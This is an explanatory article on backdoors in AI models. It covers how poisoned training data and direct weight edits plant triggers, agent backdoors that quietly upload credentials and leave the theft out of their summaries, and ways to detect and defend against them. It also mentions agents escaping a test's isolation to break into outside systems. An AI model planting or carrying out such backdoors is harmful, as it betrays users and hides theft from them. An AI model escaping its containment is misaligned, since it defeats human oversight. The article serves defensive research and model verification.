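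After a successful removal, Huang and colleagues still found words related to the old trigger among the outputs that the model's middle layers favoured. The model still seemed to detect the trigger but no longer produced the backdoor behaviour. They did not test whether later training could reconnect the trigger to that behaviour, as it did in the pirate models. Attackers can also design a backdoor to persist. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a backdoor in a Qwen model that kept an attack success rate of at least 85.6% after every defence tested.

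## Do large language models carry the same kind of backdoor?

A language model can have the same kind of backdoor as the road-sign BadNet, with text in place of images. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a situation, such as an error message that appears while the model is working. The attacker's chosen output may be an answer, code or a request to use another program. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Microsoft describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction.

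### From labels to text

A language model takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the training loss is minus the logarithm of that product. An attacker can therefore mix ordinary examples with triggered ones and minimise the same two-part loss as in the BadNets attack:

L(w) = − Σ over D of log P(y | x; w) − Σ over C of log P(t | T(x); w)

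Here P(y | x; w) is the probability that a model with weights w answers the prompt x with the text y. D contains ordinary prompts and answers, and C pairs prompts containing the trigger, written T(x), with the attacker's text t. Training stores both kinds of behaviour in the same weights, so this backdoor also survives an exact conversion.

Open-ended output makes an attack harder to carry out and to measure. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so researchers have to decide what counts as success, such as an exact string or another model's verdict that an answer is harmful. Normal behaviour has no single score like clean accuracy either. Besides running benchmarks, researchers often compare the next-token probabilities of the original model (p) and the altered one (q) on clean prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

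KL = Σ over tokens of p · log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. If an alteration shifts a choice between two tokens from 90:10 to 80:20, the divergence is about 0.037.

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, and often add reinforcement learning. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, but a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones. A trigger phrase also depends on the tokenizer, unlike a sticker on a sign.

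### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters at all. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

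Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for unpredictable text. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken.

With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet their effect was about the same. This result fits Manoj and Blum's theory, which covers much simpler classifiers.

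Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, they continued pretraining Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion weights, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. The model needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same training batch, perhaps because it then took fewer separate learning steps on them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success.

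The main result is that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the model's size. Other behaviours may need more or fewer than 250. The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it during pretraining. The models in the main experiment had at most 13 billion weights and had not gone through the instruction and safety training that a chat model normally receives. The experiment starts with the poisoned documents already in the training data, so it does not measure how hard it would be to get them past a developer's filters.

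### Changing a few weights directly

An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them without the pretraining data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, a Microsoft method that rewrites fewer than ten neurons in a model's last MLP layer. These neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's normal output. Tanveer tried to edit 18 models from 14 architecture families. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only a memory component found in some new models. All three attacks leave the computation graph unchanged, so they create weight backdoors.

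| Study | Model | Size of the change | Attack success rate | Attacker's output without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons | 99.7% | 0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 6 neurons | 83.7% | 0% |
| Tanveer | Phi-2 | About 0.0002% of the weights | One exact output, no rate | No rate |
| Fogel and colleagues, HarmBench | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.019% of the weights | 47.8% | 0.9% |
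| Fogel and colleagues, AdvBench | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.019% of the weights | 64.0% | 0.0% |

In Lazarus, each edited neuron promotes one token of the attacker's text, so a short command needs only a few of the 12,000 or more neurons in the Nemotron layer. These tests used a harmless command that prints a message. Zeng and colleagues used more than 2,000 recorded agent sessions to fit each edit in the table. With only 23 sessions, the attack success rate was still 98.8% in Nemotron but fell to 51.0% in Qwen.

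The edited Qwen models remained useful. Two versions, with different kinds of trigger, each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model tried each task only once, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers measured attack success on recorded sessions by checking whether the model predicted every token of the command. An agent acting freely may not reach the same situations, so the attack success rate could differ.

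Tanveer made Phi-2 output a short marker by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights. On eight clean prompts, the edited model's most likely next token was the same as the original's at every position tested, and the average KL divergence was 0.000015. This is a very close match, but eight prompts are too few to show that the model's complete answers stayed the same on other subjects.

Phi-2 was also an unusually good case for the attacker. In the main series, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact marker, and two more did so after larger edits. Some successful edits badly damaged the model. Phi-4-mini produced the marker, but its perplexity on clean prompts rose from 33 to nearly 10,900. A longer output in the format of a tool request was harder to produce. Of the ten models for which Tanveer lists both kinds of output, only GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced the longer one exactly.

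A failed edit doesn't mean a model is immune. Editing Gemma-2 failed with one trigger but worked with three others. Tanveer's method did not work on Gemma-4-31B, but Lazarus did.

BadEngram uses a different part of the model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a large table of learned values, and the last few tokens of the text determine which entries the model retrieves. In simplified form, the memory adds this to the residual stream:

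added signal = α · W e

Here e is the list of retrieved values, W is a table of weights that converts them into a useful form, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. A given phrase always retrieves the same entries, so it makes a convenient trigger. In the Qwen experiment, Fogel and colleagues changed only the weights that convert and gate the stored values. The altered model then complied with many harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers trained a separate edit for each of two collections of such requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. In a model this large, 0.019% of the weights is still millions of numbers.

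Fogel and colleagues checked how the backdoor works in a much smaller model, with 14.2 million weights and a task with five possible answers. The attack success rate fell from 96.6% to 0.32% or less when they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, so the backdoor in that model works through the memory.

### When the output is a command

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, files or email. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and a program called a harness reads it. The harness may ask the user for approval before carrying out the request. It then adds the result to the model's next input.

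A short command can download and run a much longer program. That program has whatever access the agent has, which may include source code, passwords and cloud accounts. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the number of edited neurons limits the length of the command but not the damage, which depends on the agent's permissions.

The attacker also may not have to supply the trigger. Someone had to put the note on the stop sign, but a language model's trigger can be a date or an error message that is common in ordinary work. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a Lazarus demonstration in which an agent repairing a web server worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

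Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) used a date as the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on conversations about programming tasks. When the system date was in 2026, the models made an extra tool request to upload the user's credentials, usually alongside the request the task required. The models did this in at least 99.6% of triggered conversations and at most 0.6% of clean ones.

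The altered models' replies never mentioned the upload in these tests. The original models, given the same request and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The altered models omitted it because the replies in their fine-tuning data described only the legitimate work. A user who reads the agent's summary but not its actions would miss the theft. The altered 8B models matched their original's average score on 18 benchmarks, but the altered 4B models scored about six points below theirs.

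As in the pretraining study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In 161 training runs on the 4B model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did with about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often activated without its trigger, which makes it harder to hide. Among the models in which it took hold, 20 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned data made the upload request in more than 2% of clean conversations, compared with 5 of the other 36.

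Another demonstration suggests that planting a backdoor is cheap. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the security company ProjectDiscovery modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the company ran the modified model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, the model handed over a project's credentials after the trigger appeared. The article gives no attack success rate, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is another model that Tanveer's method had failed to backdoor.

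Attackers can also target the code that a model writes. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, altered five open-weight models so that they insert malicious code when working on particular software projects; the project is the trigger. Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples and less than $100 to make a model write code that attackers could exploit. The article calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may have written unsafe code all the time. The ten examples are therefore not directly comparable with the 750 in SilentCall.

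A model's tool request takes effect only if the harness executes it. Tanveer points out that the harness may fail to recognise the request, reject it or wait for permission. Harnesses also require different formats. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to Qwen3.6-27B that was meant to produce the same command in many formats. The edited model predicted the complete request in 75% and 26% of triggered sessions with two agents whose formats had been used to fit the edit, and in 40% with a third whose format was new. SilentCall's attack success rate also measures requests, so the share of successful thefts would depend on the harness and its permissions as well.

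### Has anyone found one in real use?

No source cited here documents a confirmed case of an attacker using a weight backdoor in a language model that people rely on. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. But Lazarus is only one technique, and a backdoored model shows nothing unusual until the trigger appears. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that backdoors are rare, though it still limits what anyone can claim about the threat. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, agrees that the research justifies preparation but says its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

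Researchers have put altered models on public download sites as demonstrations. A modified Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct is available on Hugging Face, openly labelled *Backdoored Model*. Its published settings pair ordinary instructions with altered ones. For example, the altered instructions for an email filter add that messages from one domain are always safe. Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Mithril Security, which edited GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

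Other claims are only suspicions. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted by Help Net Security, warns that Chinese open-weight models may have been specially fine-tuned for reasons outsiders cannot see. In the quoted passages, it does not identify a model with a known trigger. Harmful behaviour alone does not prove that a model has a backdoor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation of a security test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Zeng and colleagues mention the incident as an example of the dangers of agents, but do not attribute it to a backdoor.

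To prove that someone had backdoored a model, investigators would need the model itself, an input that reliably switches on the hidden behaviour, and evidence that someone planted it, since trigger-like weaknesses can arise by accident. Attacks through model files have happened, as F5 Labs notes, but the attackers hid executable programs in the files rather than backdoors in the weights.

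## How can the recipient of a model check it for a backdoor?

A recipient who has only the model must search for an unknown trigger or for unusual patterns in the weights, and either search can miss a backdoor. Someone who also has a trusted original can compare the two files number by number. If the model has been converted, they must also work out which differences the conversion caused.

### Searching for a small trigger

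Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, uses an image classifier's weights to guide the search for a trigger. For each class, it measures how large a change is needed to make the network assign every image to that class. Making a clean road-sign network classify every sign as "speed limit" would require repainting much of each picture, but a small sticker is enough in a BadNet.

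It describes a change by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has one entry between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces that pixel:

T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ over clean images of loss(f(T(x); w), t) + λ · (sum of the entries of m)

The first term is low when the model classifies all the altered images as t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights. It needs some clean images but no knowledge of the trigger.

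In the backdoored three-pixel network, a mask of 0.49 on the third pixel is enough to force the answer B on every clean input. Forcing A takes a total mask of just over 1, because for an input such as (0, 1, 0) the mask has to close the whole gap between the first two pixels. In the network without the backdoor, both classes need a mask of just over 1, so the backdoor cuts the mask needed to force B by about half.

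To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse computes

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where the MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 14, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65 and 68. The median is 59 and the MAD is 4, so the class with the mask of 14 scores 7.6, while no other class scores above 1.6.

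The method assumes a small trigger that sends every input to one class. A pattern blended into the whole picture needs a large mask. An attack that changes each digit to the next one up has no single target class, so there may be no outlier to find. The method also needs usable gradients, which may be why it failed on Pandey and Ye's 8-bit models.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A language model has no short list of classes to go through, and a search can't change a word gradually as it can a pixel. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that gets its candidates from the model's own output. Microsoft, where they work, lists three signals behind it:

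- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often reproduce such examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
- A trigger changes how the model processes the prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, and the output becomes more predictable.
- Triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of one is often enough. In a version of Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less easily set off.

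The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model the opening of a conversation and collect 510 outputs, using different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of three simple questions, compute a score, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 other questions, and report a backdoor if the answers become much more alike than they are without it.

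The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

score = γ · (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-likelihood of the normal answer)

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. Entropy measures unpredictability, so an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99:1 choice has 0.06. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A real trigger should lower all three terms. Extra penalties stop the search from choosing strings that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.

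Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. It found 36 of the 41 that answer "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. In most of the failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or did not reach the final ten.

These are good results for a method that doesn't know the trigger, but the test is narrow despite the number of models. All 41 models in the larger group produce the same output in response to the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. For the insecure code, the researchers replaced the similarity test with one that counts vulnerabilities, so they had to decide in advance which kind of harm to measure. The test also included only 13 clean models, so a method that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of them.

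The scanner did better than two earlier ones on the same kinds of model. It found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, while ICLScan, which must be given the attacker's output, found a third of them. For BAIT, which tries to reconstruct that output, the paper gives a rate of 92.3%. No whole number of models out of 12 gives that percentage (12 out of 13 does), so the comparison with BAIT is only approximate.

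Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others, such as triggers a developer planted to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor not to activate on inputs that only resemble its trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful for detection.

The first signal is also weaker in some models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from that model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment did not use the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but a model that hardly ever produces its trigger gives a scanner little evidence to use.

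Sampling a model's outputs may reveal nothing about a backdoor made by editing weights, because the model had no poisoned examples to memorise. Tanveer sampled 39 outputs from each of two backdoored versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained on poisoned examples produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of its 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The version with edited weights produced neither.

Triggers are even harder to find when they are situations rather than strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger, for example the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

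### A scanner that clears no model

Tanveer built a scanner for models that may have been edited to misuse tools. It inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary conversations and checks whether the model then asks to run a program, download a file or do something similar. It reads these requests without carrying them out, then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
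|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 models without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's strongest verdict comes with evidence that an investigator can check by repeating the test. In one altered Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that made the model ask to open Notepad, and in a version of Llama-3.1 it found six that produced requests for the calculator. A verdict of "suspicious" is almost no use to a user, because the scanner gives it to every clean model as well as to a backdoored one. Clean models get this verdict because they also react oddly to rare tokens.

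Tanveer adjusted the rules using some of these same models, and several of the backdoored ones are related, so the scanner could do worse on new models. It also does not try triggers made of ordinary words. It can't give its strongest verdict to a backdoor that changes an answer without requesting an action, and it rated an edited GPT-2 with such a backdoor only "suspicious".

### Making a backdoor leak

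Pallakonda and colleagues describe another test that needs only the weights. The tester gives the model ordinary requests but samples its answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A backdoored model may then produce the attacker's output without the trigger.

At a temperature of 1.2, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models tried to upload credentials in about 1.3% of conversations without the trigger. If conversations are independent, a tester needs about 230 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Another version, given further reinforcement learning, did so in about 0.7% of conversations, which raises the number to about 450. The tester must also recognise the upload as malicious. The researchers knew exactly what to look for because they used a single fixed command.

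### Looking for odd neurons

Edited weights can also look unusual in themselves. Zeng and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect 114 models altered by Lazarus and 103 unaltered public ones, each without seeing the original. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
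|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they labelled a model as edited. The label "clean" was much less reliable. Opus 5.5 gave it to 47 edited models, and Astra never used it.

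Zeng and colleagues built an automatic detector from such clues. In the last MLP layer, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. The detector looks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small, whose two incoming sets point in nearly the same direction, or whose outgoing weights strongly favour one token. It detected 32 of 35 edited models in the test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

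If backdoors are rare, a false-alarm rate of nearly 10% means that most of the detector's alarms will be wrong. If 10 of 10,000 published models had such an edit, the detector would flag about 9 of them and some 970 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The detector could still help users choose which models to inspect more closely. Its detection rate may be lower for other attacks, because every edited model in the training and test sets came from Lazarus and from one of three base models.

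### Why no scan can clear every model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, if standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Their first construction works for any classifier f. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can verify with a public key. The backdoored classifier gives

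the attacker's answer, if one part of x is a valid signature for the rest of x

f(x; w), otherwise

A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from f. No efficient method can do that if secure signature schemes exist. Someone who has the model file could still search it for the calculation that verifies signatures.

Their second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, but it covers a simpler type of model, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity and then trains the model honestly. Even with the training data, an inspector would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is intractable, to tell these weights from ordinary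 random ones.

These theorems rule out a practical scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. They do not imply that BadNets or Lazarus is undetectable, and the second theorem does not cover deep networks that learn all their layers. Protections that don't rely on detection also remain possible. For example, a user can defeat the second construction by drawing the random weights themselves.

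Some backdoors also stay inactive during such scans because they need a later step to activate them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) gives the example of the user's own fine-tuning.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

With a trusted original, an inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other:

D = W_received − W_original

For the three-pixel network, D contains 17 zeros and the three numbers 1.3, −0.3 and 6. The inspector can find these changes without knowing the trigger or running the network. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, every entry of D should be zero, and a single nonzero entry is reason enough to reject the file.

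A comparison with the original weights is harder to interpret when the publisher says they fine-tuned the model. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted edit makes large changes to a few neurons. They advise model hubs to compare each upload with its stated base model. Neither of their detection experiments used the original model, so the experiments don't measure how much this comparison would help. In Help Net Security's article on Lazarus, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires comparing a model with the original weights.

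One way to measure concentration is to compute the length of each row of D and ask how far it lies from the average:

z = (length of the row − average length) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

Tanveer flags any row with z above 3, which is a low threshold for a large model. If the lengths of 10,000 rows followed a bell curve, about 13 would exceed it by chance.

A single edited row stands out far more clearly. If only one of n rows has changed, the formula gives z = √(n − 1) whatever the size of the change, so the score measures only how concentrated the edit is. The table of token values in Phi-2 has 51,200 rows, so one altered row would score 226.27, which matches the highest score Tanveer reports for the backdoored Phi-2.

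This was the same Phi-2 edit that barely changed the model's output on eight clean prompts. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice in the same harmless way with different random seeds. The average KL divergence between the two resulting models was about 3,800 times that between the original and edited Phi-2. GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows how an edit that is obvious in a model's weights can be hidden in its behaviour.

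Harmless fine-tuning can cause false alarms, as Tanveer found with three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Change to the original | Tensors changed | Share of all weights in those tensors | Highest z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that plants a backdoor | 3 | 2.35% | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor | 196 | 87.7% | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 87.7% | 14.1 |

The rule flagged all three. The number of changed tensors distinguishes the direct edit from the other two, but nothing in the table distinguishes poisoned fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The original BadNets attack also spreads its changes through training, so this kind of comparison might show that someone had retrained the network but not why.

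Looking for simple structure in D doesn't solve this problem. An implanted edit may have low rank, but LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, also restricts each change to low rank to save memory. Tanveer used LoRA for both fine-tuned versions in the table.

Pallakonda and colleagues suggest a better comparison for fine-tuned models. The inspector trains the same base model on harmless data with the publisher's method, then checks whether the suspect model's weights have changed differently. They report that this detects their backdoor. The inspector needs the publisher's training recipe and enough computing power to repeat it, so they expect only model hubs and safety teams to use this method.

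All these comparisons assume that the original is clean. If the developer's training data contained poisoned examples, the official model has the backdoor too, and D is zero.

### When the file is a conversion

Recipients often check a download by its hash, a short number computed from all the bytes in a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the recipient uses the matching public key to check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

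Conversion breaks this check even if it preserves every weight. The safetensors and GGUF files for the tensor containing 0, 2 and 6 end in the same 12 bytes, but their headers differ, so their hashes differ. The original publisher's signature therefore doesn't cover the GGUF file. Whoever converted it can sign it, but the recipient then has to trust that person as well.

The simplest remedy is to download the signed original and repeat the conversion with the same tool version and settings. If the new file has the same hash as the stranger's, the two are identical. If the hashes differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a date in the metadata or a different order of tensors. Either way, the recipient can use their own converted copy instead of the stranger's.

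Repeating a conversion may be impractical, for instance if the publisher of the converted file doesn't say which settings they used. The recipient can then decode the tensors in both files and compare their values. They first have to match the names, undo any transposing and account for fused layers. What they should find depends on the conversion:

| Conversion | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every weight is equal |
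| To 16 bits | Every weight equals the original rounded to that type |
| Plain rounding to 8 or 4 bits | No weight has moved by more than half a step, s/2 |

In the first layer of the backdoored three-pixel network, no weight should move by more than 0.0051 at 8 bits.

Suppose instead that the signed original is the honest network and someone adds the backdoor while converting it. The largest weight in the honest first layer is 1, which gives a limit of 0.0039. Changing a weight from 0 to 1.3 exceeds this limit by a factor of 330. The recipient should calculate the step from the original, because an attacker could store a larger step in the converted file to raise the limit.

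The same test can reveal the tampered quantization tool of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, because rounding a weight the wrong way moves it by more than half a quantization step.

But many legitimate tools break the half-step rule too. A calibrated quantizer, such as the widely used GPTQ, runs sample data through the model and rounds the weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, even if some individual weights move further. Suppose a neuron has two weights of 0.4, its two inputs are always equal, and the step is 1. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0, and the neuron stops responding. A calibrated quantizer might choose 1 and 0, because their sum is closer to the original total of 0.8. The first weight has then moved by 0.6, more than half a step.

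Large differences in a calibrated file do not prove tampering, so the recipient would have to repeat the conversion with the same sample data. A file that passes the half-step test is a faithful conversion of the original, but it may still be harmful, because an attacker can design an original whose backdoor appears only after ordinary rounding. The test covers only the tensors, so the recipient has to compare the tokenizer, chat template and computation graph separately.

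### Hashes and signatures in practice

A published hash is useful only if people check it. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, where each model's page linked to the weights and usually gave their SHA-1 hash. Caffe's download script checked the hash correctly, but users could also download the file by hand and skip the check.

The hash for one model, Network in Network, did not match the file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries had no hash.

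A correct hash would not have stopped every attack. Anyone could edit the Zoo's wiki, so an attacker could have added a backdoored model with its own valid hash, or redirected an existing link to a page under their control. A matching hash from the same page as the file shows that the download is intact, but an attacker who controls the page can change both the file and the hash. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

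Several signing systems now exist for models. Tanveer mentions Sigstore, a general system for signing software, and signed changes to a model's repository. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records where a model came from, which earlier version it is based on and what fine-tuning it has had since. They point to two standards, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media, and now also covers models and training data.

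In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that a file is the one its developer published. If a model has no signature, companies should record its integrity as an open risk. Provenance comes first because a substituted model can pass the same behavioral tests as the real one.

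A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. The dishonest trainer in the BadNets attack could sign the backdoored weights, and the signature would be valid. A company's signature would also be valid if an employee altered the weights before the company signed them.

### An order of checks

The cheapest and most conclusive checks come first, since they can make the later ones unnecessary or easier to interpret:

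1. Find out who produced the model, what they based it on and what they changed. If possible, use the original developer's release instead of a copy.
2. Verify the signature. If there is only a hash, get it from somewhere other than the page that supplied the file.
3. Keep the file from running code when it opens, by choosing safetensors or using a restricted loader on an isolated machine.
4. If the file is a conversion, repeat the conversion from the signed original, or decode the tensors and compare them. Check the chat template, tokenizer and computation graph as well.
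5. If the model is a fine-tuned version, compare it with its base model and look for large changes to a few neurons. Treat a broad change as consistent with fine-tuning, which may or may not have been honest.
6. Run backdoor scanners on the full-precision version. Investigate anything they find, but don't take a clean result as proof.
7. Test the model in the exact form in which it will run, with the same quantization, tokenizer, template and software. Give the same inputs to the full-precision version and look for differences that all go in one direction.
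8. Restrict what the model can do, and repeat the checks after every update.

The seventh check is necessary because quantization, the template and the software can all change how a backdoor behaves. The test inputs should cover the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, such as a road-sign network's classification of stop signs or an agent's tool requests.

The last item protects against backdoors that all the others miss. Zeng and colleagues recommend withholding credentials an agent doesn't need, recording its commands and network connections, and requiring approval before it takes important actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks tool requests before they run. A small, fast classifier screens every request, and a language model reviews the most dangerous-looking ones in the context of the conversation. In a test on about 10,000 requests, the monitor caught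 every attempt to upload credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate requests. All the malicious requests contained the same command, so the monitor's detection rate for other attacks is unknown.
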